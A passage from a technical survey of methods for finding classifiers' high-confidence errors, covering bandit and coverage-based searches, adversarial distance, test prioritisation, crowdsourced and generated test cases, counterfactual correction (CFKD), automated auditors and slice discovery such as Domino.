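After step 4, group A has 3 photographs left. It had 4 left after its first result, so that result now has a weight of 3/4, and w(A) is 1.75. A's average reward is still 0.8, but its bonus has dropped to 1.23 while C's has risen to 1.63, so the search samples C. The prediction is correct, which lowers C's average reward to 0.29. Group B then scores slightly higher than C because the search has sampled B less, even though B's only label so far was for a correct prediction.

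If the photograph at step 6 turns out to be correct, the average for A falls to 0.34. Without the weights it would be 0.47, which is too optimistic for a group with only two photographs left. The weights correct this only partly, because if every label in a group has been an error, the average stays at 0.8 however few errors remain.

### The experiment and its outlier baselines

Lakkaraju and colleagues tested the search on four datasets, with τ at 0.65 and a budget of 20% of the pool. Two contained 10,000 sentences each, one for classifying opinions of films as positive or negative and the other for classifying statements as subjective or objective. The researchers removed some kinds of sentence from the training data in both. The other two datasets were the Amazon reviews and the cat and dog photographs described earlier.

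They measured regret, the gap in total reward between an ideal policy and the actual search. On all four datasets, the full method had lower regret than random labelling, labelling the least confident predictions in the pool, and two baselines based on outlier detection. One outlier baseline picked the inputs with the largest average distance from the training data. The other picked the inputs farthest from their closest training example, which is the kNN score with k = 1. Both did worse than the full method even though they were the only methods that used the training data.

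That result is evidence against relying on distance alone, but it is weak evidence about modern detectors. The baselines used plain Euclidean distance between lists of words or image patches rather than between a neural network's features. They also ranked the pool once and didn't use the oracle's answers, while the bandit search could adjust after every label. The experiment doesn't show how much of the bandit search's advantage came from this feedback and how much from better groups.

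Another experiment compared bandit algorithms on the same groups. The version with the shrinking correction did best on three datasets. On the Amazon reviews, a standard algorithm that discounts all old results at a fixed rate did slightly better, but only with a well-chosen rate. On the photographs, the search sampled heavily from a group of white chihuahuas until none were left, and labelled few white cats.

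### Two assumptions

The search can beat random labelling only if errors cluster. Suppose a pool of 1,000 inputs contains 100 errors and the budget is 200 labels. If every group has the same 10% error rate, the search will find about 20 errors whichever groups it picks. If all 100 errors are in one group of 150 inputs, the search can use 50 labels to find that group and the other 150 to label all of it.

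The features used in the search also have to distinguish errors from correct predictions, or the search does no better than chance. But they don't have to come from the classifier. A search that uses features for shape as well as colour can group the white dogs together even if the classifier ignores shape. A classifier that ignores shape is a serious problem for outlier detectors that rely on its features.

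Lakkaraju and colleagues found that errors did cluster in their experiments. They measured this with entropy, which is lower when a few groups contain most of the errors. Entropy was 32–37% lower for their groups than for random groups of the same sizes. However, they had created most of the errors themselves by removing whole kinds of input from the training data, so the clusters were partly built in. A deployed model's errors may be more scattered.

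### Rewarding different errors

The bandit search gets the same reward for finding a tenth white chihuahua as for finding the first example of a new problem. Bansal and Weld object that this gives the operator an incomplete picture of the model's weaknesses. When the pet dataset's training data contained no black cats, the first five errors found by an ideal bandit policy were mostly photographs of similar tabby cats near a cage. The reward also ignores how well the errors show the extent of a weak spot and how many inputs fall within it.

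Their alternative rewards coverage. Write Q for the inputs labelled so far and S for the errors among them. The utility is

U(Q) = Σ c(x) · max over q in S of sim(x, q)

where the sum runs over every input x in the pool. The similarity, sim(x, q) = e^(−d(x, q)/σ), is 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 with distance. The constant σ sets how quickly it falls. An error thus "covers" the inputs near it, and the utility counts only the closest error for each input.

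Suppose a pool has two groups of three photographs, all with confidence 0.9. Similarity is 0.8 between photographs in the same group and 0 between groups. Finding an error in the first group adds 0.9 × (1 + 0.8 + 0.8) = 2.34. A second error there adds only 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, because it raises the coverage of one photograph from 0.8 to 1. An error in the other group would add another 2.34.

Bansal and Weld prove that such diminishing returns always hold, meaning that an error never adds more utility to a set of labelled inputs than to any subset of it. A standard theorem then guarantees that a greedy search, which always takes the error with the largest gain, gets at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the best possible utility. This guarantee requires knowing in advance which inputs are errors.

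A real search has to estimate this. Bansal and Weld's method, Greedy-conf, starts with an error probability φ₀ based on the model's confidence, and revises it as labels arrive for the same cluster:

φ(x) = (λ · φ₀(x) + errors found in the cluster) / (λ + labels bought in the cluster)

For example, with φ₀ = 0.1 and λ = 5, finding two errors among three labelled inputs raises the error probability to (0.5 + 2)/8 = 0.31. The search then picks the input with the highest product of error probability and gain in coverage.

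They recreated the four earlier datasets and compared Greedy-conf with the bandit search and with an all-knowing greedy search.

| Dataset | Gain over the bandit search | Share of the all-knowing search's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective and objective sentences | 24.1% | 63.1% |
| Film opinions | 42.7% | 58.8% |
| Amazon reviews | 41.9% | 73.5% |
| Cats and dogs | 46.4% | 48.3% |

The last column averages 60.9%. An optimal choice of inputs could score higher than the all-knowing search, which Bansal and Weld call an upper bound, because that search is also greedy. If it reached only the guaranteed 63% of the optimum, 60.9% of its utility would be about 38% of the optimum. The gains over the bandit are also less impressive than they look, because the table scores both searches on coverage, while the bandit was designed to maximise the number of errors found. Even labelling the least confident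 predictions gave better coverage than the bandit.

Labelling the least confident predictions did even better in a later comparison by Maurer and Bennette, where it gave higher coverage than the coverage search on all four datasets. They took 1,000 random samples of 1,000 inputs from each dataset and allowed 100 labels per search. They attribute the result to the utility function, which multiplies similarity by the confidence of the covered inputs rather than the confidence of the error. An error at confidence 0.66 therefore counts for nearly as much as one at 0.99 if both are close to the same confident predictions, and it is much easier to find.

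### Looking for more errors than expected

As Maurer and Bennette argue, some errors just above the threshold are to be expected even from a calibrated model. Their own utility function gives more credit for errors at high confidence. It is based on the facility location problem, in which a company places warehouses so that customers have one nearby:

W(Q) = Σ ln(1/(1 − c(q))) − average distance from an input in the pool to the closest error found

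The sum runs over the errors found. An error at confidence 0.65 adds 1.05 and one at 0.95 adds 3.00. The second term rewards a search for finding errors that are spread over the pool. The search estimates where errors are likely by fitting a logistic regression to the oracle's answers, using the features and the confidence as inputs.

The reward doesn't fully remove the advantage of checking low-confidence predictions. In a calibrated model, checking a prediction at 0.65 confidence has an expected reward of 0.35 × 1.05 = 0.37, against 0.05 × 3.00 = 0.15 at 0.95. Maximising the sum of rewards alone favours high-confidence predictions only if the labels show that the model is overconfident there.

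Maurer and Bennette compared the searches by the ratio of errors found to errors expected from the confidence scores. On the two sentence datasets, where overconfidence was worst just above the threshold, all the searches did about equally well. The facility location search usually did best on the Amazon reviews and the photographs, where the models were overconfident at higher confidence levels. On the photographs, its median ratio was 1.2 times that of the coverage search and 1.6 times that of the bandit search.

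Bennette, Maurer and Sisti (2020), in *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors*, dropped the clusters and looked for fragile predictions instead. For each image x, their method constructs a counterfactual x′, a copy changed as little as possible so that the prediction flips. It starts with a heavily altered copy that already gets a different label, and moves it closer to the original in small steps for as long as the label stays different. The adversarial distance is

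AdvDist(x) = average change per pixel between x and x′ − F(c(x))

where F gives the typical change for predictions with that confidence, estimated by fitting a curve to the whole pool. Suppose predictions at confidence 0.95 typically flip after an average change of 0.010 per pixel. An image that flips after 0.004 has an adversarial distance of −0.006, which suggests that the model is more confident than it should be. The oracle labels the images with the lowest distances first.

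The researchers tested this on three image classifiers, each with a different defect. One was trained without images of black cats. Another was trained to tell men from women in colour photographs but tested on greyscale ones. The third, for shoes, was overfitted by training for too long. The researchers first corrected the confidence scores on validation data so that the search would not simply detect poor calibration. Each result is an average over 1,000 random pools of 2,000 images.

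On the cats and dogs, adversarial distance found four times the expected number of errors with the first 20 labels, and still more than twice after 50. The bandit and coverage searches and random labelling all found almost exactly the expected number. Results on the shoes were similar. On the faces, the other methods found nearly twice as many errors as expected, but so did random labelling, because the switch to grey images had made the model overconfident in general.

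A high ratio from such a search doesn't show that the model is overconfident overall, because the search may have found one group that the model handles badly, like the white dogs in the earlier calibration example.

Adversarial distance finds fewer errors in total than labelling the least confident predictions, so it is a poor choice for an operator who only wants to find as many errors as possible. It uses few labels, but it also has to run the model many times on each image. *Generalized Adversarial Distances to Efficiently Discover Classifier Errors* (2021) kept the goal of finding more errors than the confidence scores imply.

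Bennette and colleagues also checked whether searches keep labelling inputs from one region, as Bansal and Weld had feared. For each search, they measured the average distance from each input in the pool to the closest input the search had labelled. This distance was about the same for all the methods, including random labelling. That is somewhat reassuring, but the distances were based on pixels, which can differ a lot between two examples of the same problem. Most of the errors that adversarial distance found among the pets were dogs with light fur or on a light background.

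### Ranking tests without feedback

Software engineers study a similar problem under the name "test input prioritisation". They rank all the unlabelled test inputs once, so that people who label them in that order find errors early. Many of their rankings use surprise scores, which measure how far a network's activations for an input are from those for its training data. These are outlier scores, and one variant uses the Mahalanobis distance. Weiss and Tonella (2022), in *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization*, compared such methods on 32,200 trained models and found that softmax confidence did as well as the best of the more elaborate ones.

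Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality*, tested a mixture of the two approaches, called DuFP. It estimates from nearby training examples how strongly the best rival label competes with the predicted one, which gives an ambiguity score. It also measures how few training examples with the predicted label are nearby, which gives an atypicality score. After rescaling both to run from 0 to 1, it computes

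s(x) = (1 − λ) · ambiguity(x) + λ · atypicality(x)

with λ usually set to 0.2.

To compare rankings, the study used the average percentage of faults detected, or APFD. With N inputs and M errors,

APFD = 1 − (sum of the errors' positions in the ranking) / (N · M) + 1/(2N)

If 10 inputs contain 2 errors, in positions 1 and 4, the APFD is 1 − 5/20 + 1/20 = 0.80. A random order gives about 0.50. The table shows the results on unaltered test data as percentages.

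| Dataset | Mahalanobis surprise | Softmax confidence | DuFP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 51.4 | 83.7 | 87.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 51.5 | 77.1 | 78.8 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 50.7 | 88.7 | 90.9 |
| ImageNet-100 | 55.6 | 86.9 | 87.4 |
| AG News | 61.4 | 85.1 | 86.3 |
| DBPedia | 53.0 | 90.7 | 95.6 |

The surprise column makes outlier scores look worse than they are. Following earlier work, the researchers sorted the scores into buckets and chose inputs to fill new buckets quickly, rather than putting the most surprising inputs first. Once every bucket has an input, this method gives little basis for ordering the rest. Their test of different values of λ is more informative. Rankings were usually best with a small weight on atypicality and worse with either score alone, so being unusual carries some extra information about errors.

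APFD counts all errors, most of which are easy to find because the model has low confidence on them. A harder test used pools in which half of the inputs had been changed slightly to fool the model. On the first three datasets in the table, ranking by confidence was no better than chance, at about 50 to 52, while DuFP reached 66.8, 55.6 and 65.8.

Another ranking uses the model's training history. *Test Case Prioritization for DNNs via Neural Collapse Instability* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares the final model's probabilities with those from up to 30 saved versions of the same model. With only two possible labels, if the final model gives "cat" a probability of 0.99 and an earlier version gave it 0.60, the difference is 0.39. Inputs with large average differences rank highest, along with those on which the final model is unsure.

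With a budget of 500 labels, this method improved their measure of early error discovery by 4.9–20.6% over the competing methods. It requires saved versions of the model, which usually only the developer has. It would also miss white dogs if the model had relied on colour from early in training, because every version would then label them "cat" with high confidence.

### Language models and groups of errors

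A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so a few harmless answers don't prove that a prompt is safe. If a prompt produces a harmful answer 1% of the time, there is a 95% chance that five tries will show no failures, while 150 tries have a 78% chance of showing at least one. Running every prompt 150 times takes a lot of compute, so Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, tried to predict which apparently safe prompts were worth running more times.

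One study gave 5,694 safety test prompts to two small models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3n E4B, and collected five answers to each prompt. It trained a predictor on the failures, using the meaning and wording of the prompts, and ranked the prompts that had not yet produced a failure by how likely they were to do so. It then tested the ranking against another 150 answers per prompt.

| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3n E4B |
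|---|---|---|
| Prompts with no failure in 5 answers | 4,923 | 5,610 |
| Of these, prompts with a failure in 150 answers | 16.0% | 3.8% |
| The same share in the top 10% of the ranking | 40.8% | 7.1% |
| Improvement over random choice | 2.54 times | 1.87 times |

The results are relevant to the clustering assumption, although these failures aren't strictly unknown unknowns because the models give no confidence score. Ranking prompts only by their similarity to prompts that had already failed gave improvements of 2.40 and 1.68 times, nearly as good as the trained predictor. Nobody had removed a group from the training data to create these failures, so this is better evidence of natural clustering than the experiments with deliberately biased data. The failure labels came from an automated judge that agreed with a person on only 80% of the 200 answers checked, so some of the clusters could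 reflect the judge's mistakes.

Once a search has found a few errors, the operator may want to know how far the problem extends. Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025), in *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, studied this step using online comments and a model's internal features. The true labels are available, so the annotator says only whether a comment belongs to a particular slice. These answers are used to train a second classifier, and the annotator next labels the comments that this classifier is least certain about. Choosing comments by uncertainty is sensible here because the aim is to find the slice's boundary.

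For comments that readers had marked "disagree", 250 of a possible 12,504 answers were enough to identify membership in the slice with 85.8% accuracy. A simpler classifier recognised comments about women or Christians after a few hundred answers, but made little progress on "disagree" or "sad" comments with fewer than 1,000. Slices with characteristic words are easier to learn, so a search may give the operator a clear description of one problem but only scattered examples of another.

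*Learning What to Fail On* (2026) also uses a bandit, but for retraining. It groups a model's confirmed errors into clusters, and the bandit chooses which clusters to draw new training examples from. The bandit's reward depends on how much those examples improve the model, so it may skip a large cluster if more examples from it no longer help.

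## Searching for weaknesses by making new test cases

Searching stored data can find a kind of error only if the data include an example that triggers it. If an operator has 2,000 photographs and none shows a white dog, labelling all 2,000 won't reveal that the model misclassifies white dogs as cats. Someone has to find or make a picture of a white dog first. People, image generators and language models can all produce new test cases, but each case still needs a true label.

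### Paying people to fool a classifier

Attenberg and colleagues ran Beat the Machine as a paid game on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. They described it in a 2011 workshop paper and a 2015 journal article. Players submitted the addresses of web pages meant to fool a classifier for either hate speech or adult content. Student interns judged the pages, and players earned a bonus for each page the classifier had got wrong.

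The first versions of the game worked badly. Players waited up to a few hours to learn whether a page had counted, so the researchers started showing the classifier's output immediately. Players then mostly submitted harmless pages that the classifier had flagged, because these are much easier to find than hateful pages that it misses. Some cheated by submitting random pages and claiming that the classifier was wrong. The researchers therefore split the game into two, one for each kind of error, which let the system reject many unwanted submissions automatically.

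They also changed the payment. Players got one cent for every five pages, plus a bonus that grew with the classifier's confidence in its wrong answer, up to 50 cents at nearly 100% confidence. This made an unknown unknown worth more than a known unknown.

For comparison, reviewers checked pages the usual way, taking equal numbers at random from each band of confidence scores. This finds more errors than a plain random sample because it includes more predictions the classifier is unsure about.

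| Classifier | Errors among sampled pages | Errors among players' pages |
|---|---|---|
| Adult content | 16% | More than 25% |
| Hate speech | 9% | 27% |

The classifier was 100% confident in a quarter of the errors that players found, whereas most errors in the sample were near the decision boundary. The two methods also found different kinds of page. A model trained on pages from either method did poorly on pages from the other.

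The percentages cover only the pages that somebody judged. Players could see the classifier's verdict before submitting, so a player might have discarded fifty pages for every one submitted, and the comparison leaves out that time. The game saved the judges work, since they judged about four pages per hate speech error instead of eleven, but it may not have saved work overall. The 27% figure is also not an estimate of the classifier's error rate, because it depends on how hard the players looked.

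Players also find only what they think to look for. Attenberg and colleagues mention real web pages that express hatred of dwarves and of data miners. If no player thinks to search for such pages, the game doesn't show whether the classifier catches them.

### Asking for exceptions to a rule

Vandenhof and Law (2019), in *Contradict the Machine*, gave workers short rules as hints about how the classifier behaves. They derived the rules from a small decision tree fitted to the classifier's confident predictions. For a classifier of film reviews, one rule might be that it confidently labels a review "positive" if the review contains "best" but not "bad".

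A worker sees the rule and a real review that fits it. If the review is actually negative, the worker reports it as an unknown unknown. Otherwise, the worker rewrites it so that it is negative but still fits the rule, for example, "The best thing about this film is that it ends." A worker who can't do this can reject the task.

Vandenhof and Law tested the method on film reviews, food reviews and text messages, some of which were spam. They had removed a cluster of similar examples from each training set so that there would be errors to find. Each error found was worth 1, minus a fixed amount for the worker's action. The total was higher than for the bandit search over existing data, by 67.5% on the film reviews, 32.1% on the food reviews and 68.5% on the text messages. Part of this advantage was built into the comparison, because the bandit search could find only errors already in the test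 set, while workers could keep writing new ones.

Showing workers the rules helped a lot on the food reviews and text messages, but not on the film reviews. The film rules had a precision of only 60.7%, so about four in ten reviews that matched a rule did not get a confident "positive" prediction. Vandenhof and Law also used a bandit algorithm to choose which rule to show next, but choosing rules at random worked about as well.

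The classifier in these experiments used only which words a text contained, not their order, so it is easy to fool with a sentence like the one above. A few rules about single words probably couldn't describe a modern language model well enough to guide workers in this way.

### A contest with real photographs

The errors a model makes on sentences written to fool it may never occur in use. CATS4ML, a public contest that Google researchers launched in 2020, avoided this problem by using real photographs. Participants searched Open Images, a large public collection, for pictures that models labeled incorrectly for any of 24 labels. Aroyo and Paritosh wanted unaltered pictures that people could interpret reliably, because doctored images mainly show what a deliberate attacker could do.

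Each submission paired an image with a label and earned points if human raters disagreed with the average score that several models had given that label. This rule favours errors that many models share, which VISTA can't detect because it compares each model with its peers. An error made by only one model may not shift the average enough to earn points.

The contest drew 13,000 submissions. According to *Adversarial Test Set for Image Classification*, the organisers used them to describe failure modes and to build a new test set. A failure mode is a kind of error, such as "white dogs labelled as cats". It is more useful to a developer than a single photograph because the developer can tell from it what further examples to collect. But participants could find an error only if Open Images contained a picture of it, so the contest shared some of the limits of a search over stored data.

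### Edits that flip a prediction

A program can also make new cases by editing ordinary images into counterfactuals, which are changed just enough to change the model's answer. The edit shows which feature the model used. Suppose the program starts with an image of a white cat and looks for the smallest edit that makes the colour-based pet model answer "dog". It darkens the fur and leaves the ears, nose and body alone. A person still sees a cat, so the model must have relied on colour.

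The edited picture also reveals a new error. If the model's confidence in "dog" is above τ, the black cat is an unknown unknown, and the operator found it without a photograph of a black cat.

The hard part is keeping the edits realistic. The obvious method is to move the pixels in the direction that raises the probability of the target label c fastest:

x ← x + η · ∂f_c(x)/∂x

Here f_c(x) is the model's probability for label c, and η sets the size of each step. With a neural network, this often flips the prediction through tiny changes that a person can't see, which reveal nothing about colour or shape. In 2023, Bender, Anders and colleagues, in *Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation*, used a generative model g, which turns a list of numbers z into a picture, and changed z instead of the pixels:

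z ← z + η · ∂f_c(g(z))/∂z

Every step now gives a picture that the generator can produce, so the edit usually changes something visible. Editing continued until the classifier's confidence in the new label reached 0.8. This is above the common threshold of 0.65, so any resulting errors would be unknown unknowns.

Their main example came from toxicology, where researchers count follicles, the structures that hold egg cells, in images of rat ovaries. A "primordial" follicle has a single layer of granulosa cells, and a "growing" one has more. Attribution maps showed that a model wasn't using the cell layers as a pathologist would, but not what it was using instead. The counterfactuals changed the follicles' size.

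Size is hard to see in an attribution map because it isn't located at any particular pixel, but a classifier could easily use it as a shortcut. In a later dataset of 1,507 follicles, labelling the small ones "primordial" and the large ones "growing" would be right 82% of the time. The comparison between attribution maps and counterfactuals is not quite fair, since the maps came from the original model and the counterfactuals from a new classifier trained on cropped images.

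### Counterfactual knowledge distillation

Bender and colleagues built a correction method around these edits, called counterfactual knowledge distillation, or CFKD. The biased model is the "student", and a "teacher", ideally a human expert, judges the edits. In its current form, the method works like this:

1. Take an image and choose a different label as the target.
2. Edit the image until the student predicts the target label.
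3. Ask the teacher whether the object really belongs to the new class now.
4. If it doesn't, add the edited image to the training data under its original label. If it does, discard the image.
5. Once this is done for all the images, retrain the student on the enlarged dataset, and repeat if necessary.

Suppose the training data contain 500 black dogs and 500 white cats. If 900 of the 1,000 edits change only the colour, the teacher's labels add 450 white dogs and 450 black cats. Colour alone now gives the right label for only 1,000 of 1,900 images, or 53%, so the student has to learn something about shape.

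The teacher doesn't need to suspect that colour is the problem. In the user study by Adebayo and colleagues, people often failed to reject a biased model when they had to recognise the bias from explanations. Here the teacher only has to answer questions like "Is this still a cat?"

Feedback accuracy is the share of edits that the teacher accepts as real changes of class. In the example it is 100/1,000, or 10%, and it should rise as the student starts to use shape. Bender and colleagues use it to decide which version of the student to keep, because ordinary validation data usually contain the same shortcut as the training data. In one of their experiments, feedback accuracy and accuracy on unbiased data both rose while validation accuracy fell.

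*Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the teacher's answers mattered or whether any extra images would have helped. On the Squares dataset, the student improved when the teacher was a human or a network trained on unbiased data. When the teacher answered at random, the student's performance fell to chance.

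CFKD also worked on two datasets in which the shortcut matched the label for every training image. Methods that give more weight to rare groups can't help there, because the data contain no exceptions to the shortcut. The pet dataset without white dogs has the same problem.

Delzer and Bender compared CFKD with four other correction methods, which received the true group labels. The table gives the average accuracy, in percent, across the four groups in each dataset.

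| Dataset | Uncorrected | Best of the other four | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 | 79.6 | 94.5 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 | 92.4 | 91.5 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 | 68.7 | 79.6 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 | 80.5 | 86.6 |
| Blond, symmetric | 72.7 | 74.5 | 79.1 |
| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2 | 78.6 | 87.2 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3 | 81.3 | 78.7 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 | 81.8 | 75.4 |
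| Follicles | 72.5 | 82.7 | 83.9 |

CFKD came first on six of the nine datasets. Its lead on the follicle dataset is too small to be strong evidence, since the test set had only about 150 images. On the asymmetric version of Camelyon17, average accuracy didn't improve, and worst-group accuracy fell from 42.1% to 36.2%.

Bender helped to invent CFKD, so an independent comparison would be useful. The teacher in these tests was a network trained on balanced data. An operator who already had such a network would have little reason to correct the student, so the teacher would normally have to be a person. With four edits for each of 1,000 images, that person would have to answer 4,000 questions, which takes about 11 hours at ten seconds each. The number grows with the number of classes. With ten classes, each photograph has nine possible target labels, so four edits per label would mean 36 questions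 per photograph.

CFKD needed more computation than any of the other methods, mostly for generating the edits. It also depends heavily on how good those edits are. Bender and colleagues tried four programs for making them, with these results for average group accuracy:

| Dataset | Uncorrected | ACE | DiME | FastDiME | SCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares | 51.1 | 51.1 | 51.1 | 88.1 | 94.5 |
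| Smiling | 51.4 | 79.4 | 62.1 | 60.6 | 79.6 |
| Camelyon17 | 55.3 | 55.3 | 48.4 | 50.8 | 78.7 |

Only SCE helped on all three datasets. It tries to change one feature at a time, and when it makes several edits of the same image, it prevents later edits from changing the same feature again. ACE made no difference on Squares, although the student relied almost entirely on the background there. If a search like this finds no weakness, the editing program may have failed to expose one.

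Even a good program starts from existing images, so it produces only images similar to them. It can turn a white cat into a black one, but it is unlikely to produce the white aeroplane that the pet model also labels "cat".

### Testing a suspected feature

If the operator already suspects a particular feature, it is simpler to edit that feature and see whether the prediction changes. Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026) did this in *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* with classifiers for effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. They trained ten classifiers on data in which effusion was correlated to different degrees with the view (whether the X-ray beam entered the patient from the front or the back), then edited X-rays to show the opposite view.

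The edit changed 11% of the predictions when the training data had no such correlation, and 47% when the correlation was strongest. The AUROC on real X-rays stayed between 0.72 and 0.84 for all ten classifiers, so ordinary testing would not have revealed how much they relied on the view.

Some of the changed predictions may have been reasonable, because the edits probably altered some signs of the disease along with the view. In a separate test of the image editor, another classifier judged that changing the view had preserved the presence or absence of fluid in only 73% of the images, though that classifier also makes mistakes. The increase from 11% to 47% is therefore better evidence of a shortcut than either figure alone.

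The editor can change only the features that its developers named and labelled in advance, mainly the view, the patient's age and sex, and the disease. Someone would have to think of hospital tags before they could use the editor to test whether a model relies on them.

### Models that write test cases

In *Differences That Matter*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2025) trained a model to come up with hard cases by itself. Their system, AuditDM, uses one vision-language model, the auditor, to test another. The auditor writes a question about a photograph. It can also write instructions for an image editor, or a caption from which an image generator makes a new picture. The tested model and a group of reference models then answer the question.

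The auditor's reward, s, is 1 if the tested model's answer differs in meaning from the reference answer, and 0 otherwise. Training compares each case with others in the same group:

advantage = (s − average s in the group) / (standard deviation of s in the group + ε)

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If one of four cases gets a reward, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The successful case has an advantage of 1.73 and the others have −0.58, so training makes the auditor more likely to write cases like the successful one. If all four succeed or all four fail, every advantage is 0 and the auditor learns nothing from them.

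Liu and colleagues tested PaliGemma2-3B, a small open model, with 20,000 generated cases. An untrained auditor, told only to write difficult cases, exposed an error in 21.4% of them. After training, it exposed an error in 91.1%. Two stronger models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, supplied the correct answers, and people checked the disputed cases.

The 91.1% may be too high. In another check, people reviewed 1,000 cases where the tested model and the reference models disagreed, and found a real error in 81.3%, an ambiguous question in 11.5% and an unanswerable question in 7.2%. If both checks used equally good auditors, the overall share of real errors could reach 91.1% only if the tested model was wrong even more often when it agreed with the references, which is hard to believe. Some of the errors counted in the first check probably came from ambiguous or unanswerable questions. Even at 81%,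 training would have improved the auditor greatly.

AuditDM found more than 20 types of failure. The 3B model was weak at reading clocks and comparing sizes, for example, while the larger 28B version was worse than the 3B one at counting and recognising colours. Training the 3B model on a mixture of the generated cases and the original examples raised its score on AI2D, a test about diagrams, from 76.0 to 85.3, slightly above the 28B model's 84.6.

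Like VISTA, AuditDM can't detect an error that all the models share. Such cases earn no reward, so training steers the auditor away from them. AuditDM also doesn't take confidence into account, so an operator looking for unknown unknowns would have to measure the tested model's confidence on each failure and keep only the failures where it is above τ.

The success rate also doesn't measure how often the model fails in use. Suppose one in 10,000 user photographs shows a clock. An auditor that discovers the model has trouble with clocks can write thousands of questions about them, and nearly all will expose an error that users rarely encounter. The same auditor might never try blurred photographs, which could cause far more errors in practice. The auditor can therefore generate thousands of failures even if the model's error rate in use is low, and those failures don't show how many other kinds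 remain undiscovered.

Once trained, the auditor can write a new case in one pass, but the whole process takes a lot of computation. For one round of improving another small model, Gemma3-4B, training the auditor took 29 hours on 16 H100 processors and generating the cases took another 63 hours, for a total of almost 1,500 processor-hours. The image generator also produced poor diagrams and dense text, and new images of this kind made the retrained model worse at AI2D. Questions about existing diagrams worked much better.

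### Language models and agents

Similar systems now exist for text-only models. *ProbeLLM* (2026) uses Monte Carlo tree search, which divides its attempts between branches that have already produced failures and branches it has barely explored, so the system looks for new kinds of failure while writing variations on those it has found. It then groups related failures into failure modes.

Bad test cases are a particular danger here because a language model often writes both the question and the reference answer. If the reference answer is wrong, a correct response from the tested model looks like a failure. *ProbeLLM* therefore uses test cases whose answers can be verified.

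An agent is a language model that carries out tasks through a series of actions, so testing one takes more than a question and an answer. *ProbeAgent* (2026) explains that each test needs a working environment that responds to the agent's actions, a task that can be completed, and a program that checks the outcome. If the task were impossible, every agent would appear to fail.

ProbeAgent groups failures by cause and uses the explanations to design further tests. Across 22 agent configurations and 10 benchmarks, it collected 1,244 explained failures and produced 536 descriptions of failure modes. This averages 2.3 failures per description, so some may reflect one-off mistakes rather than recurring weaknesses.

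## Auditing a whole dataset for weak or missing groups

A generated test case can show that a model has a weakness, but not how many real inputs the weakness affects. A global dataset audit searches a whole dataset for groups that the model handles poorly or that hardly appear in it. The three main kinds of audit need different information.

| Audit | What it needs | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
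| Slice discovery | Inputs, true labels and predictions | Groups of similar inputs with a high error rate |
| Subgroup scan | A table of attributes, plus predictions and outcomes or a second dataset to compare | A description such as "men under 25" and a measure of how far the group deviates |
| Coverage or content audit | The data, often with class labels | Groups that are rare, or features that are unusually common in one class |

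### Slice discovery

With true labels for a whole test set, anyone can list the model's errors. Working out what they have in common is harder, because photographs rarely come with notes such as "white fur". The labels also have to be for new data, because a network usually fits its training data almost perfectly and little can be learned from its few errors there.

Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, set the pattern for much of the later work. Domino turns each image into an embedding, a list of numbers from CLIP, a network that places images and text in the same space. It then fits a mixture model similar to the one in PCX, but each bell-shaped cloud, or slice, also has its own mix of true labels and its own mix of predictions. The fitting procedure maximises

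Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(j) · P(zᵢ | j) · P(yᵢ | j)^γ · P(ŷᵢ | j)^γ

where zᵢ is the embedding of image i, yᵢ its true label, ŷᵢ the model's prediction, and P(j) the share of images in slice j. The constant γ sets how much the labels and predictions count compared with the embedding.

Suppose a white dog's embedding fits two equally large slices equally well. Slice A is 90% dogs and slice B is 5% dogs, and the model labels nearly everything in both "cat". With γ = 0, the dog is equally likely to belong to either slice. With γ = 1, its probability of belonging to A is 0.90/(0.90 + 0.05), or about 95%. Domino therefore tends to group images that look alike and that the model gets wrong in the same way.

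Finally, Domino chooses a phrase to describe each slice. It takes the average embedding of the slice, subtracts the average embedding of the slice's most common class, and picks the phrase whose embedding best matches the result. For a slice of white dogs, subtracting the average dog embedding should leave something close to the embedding of "white".

Wang, Adebayo and colleagues (2023), in *Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings*, group errors by their cause in the training data instead. Their method, InfEmbed, estimates how much the loss on a test input x would change if the model had been trained without the training example t:

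influence(t, x) = ∇L(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x)

Here ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's parameters, and H is the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. Each test input has one such number for every training example. InfEmbed compresses this list to about 100 numbers, then clusters the test inputs with k-means, an ordinary clustering algorithm.

A simplified version shows why this can separate inputs that look the same to the network. If only the last layer counts, and H is left out, the similarity of two inputs is

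((y − p) · (y′ − p′)) × (x · x′)

where y is the true label written as 0s and 1s, p is the list of predicted probabilities, and x is the list of last-layer features. Suppose two white dogs and a white cat have identical features, with x · x′ = 1, and the model labels all three "cat" with confidence 0.95. The similarity between the two dogs is 1.81, and between a dog and the cat it is −0.10. No outlier score based on those features could tell the animals apart, but the true labels make it easy.

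Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, search directly for a set of inputs with high loss that are also close neighbours. They link each input to its k nearest neighbours in CLIP's space. The compactness of a slice is the average number of these neighbours that also belong to the slice. Their method, MCSD, gives every input a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1 and maximises

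Σ wᵢ lᵢ + λ Σ wᵢ wⱼ qᵢⱼ

where lᵢ is the loss on input i, and qᵢⱼ is 1 if j is one of i's nearest neighbours and 0 otherwise. A cap on the total weight limits the size of the slice.

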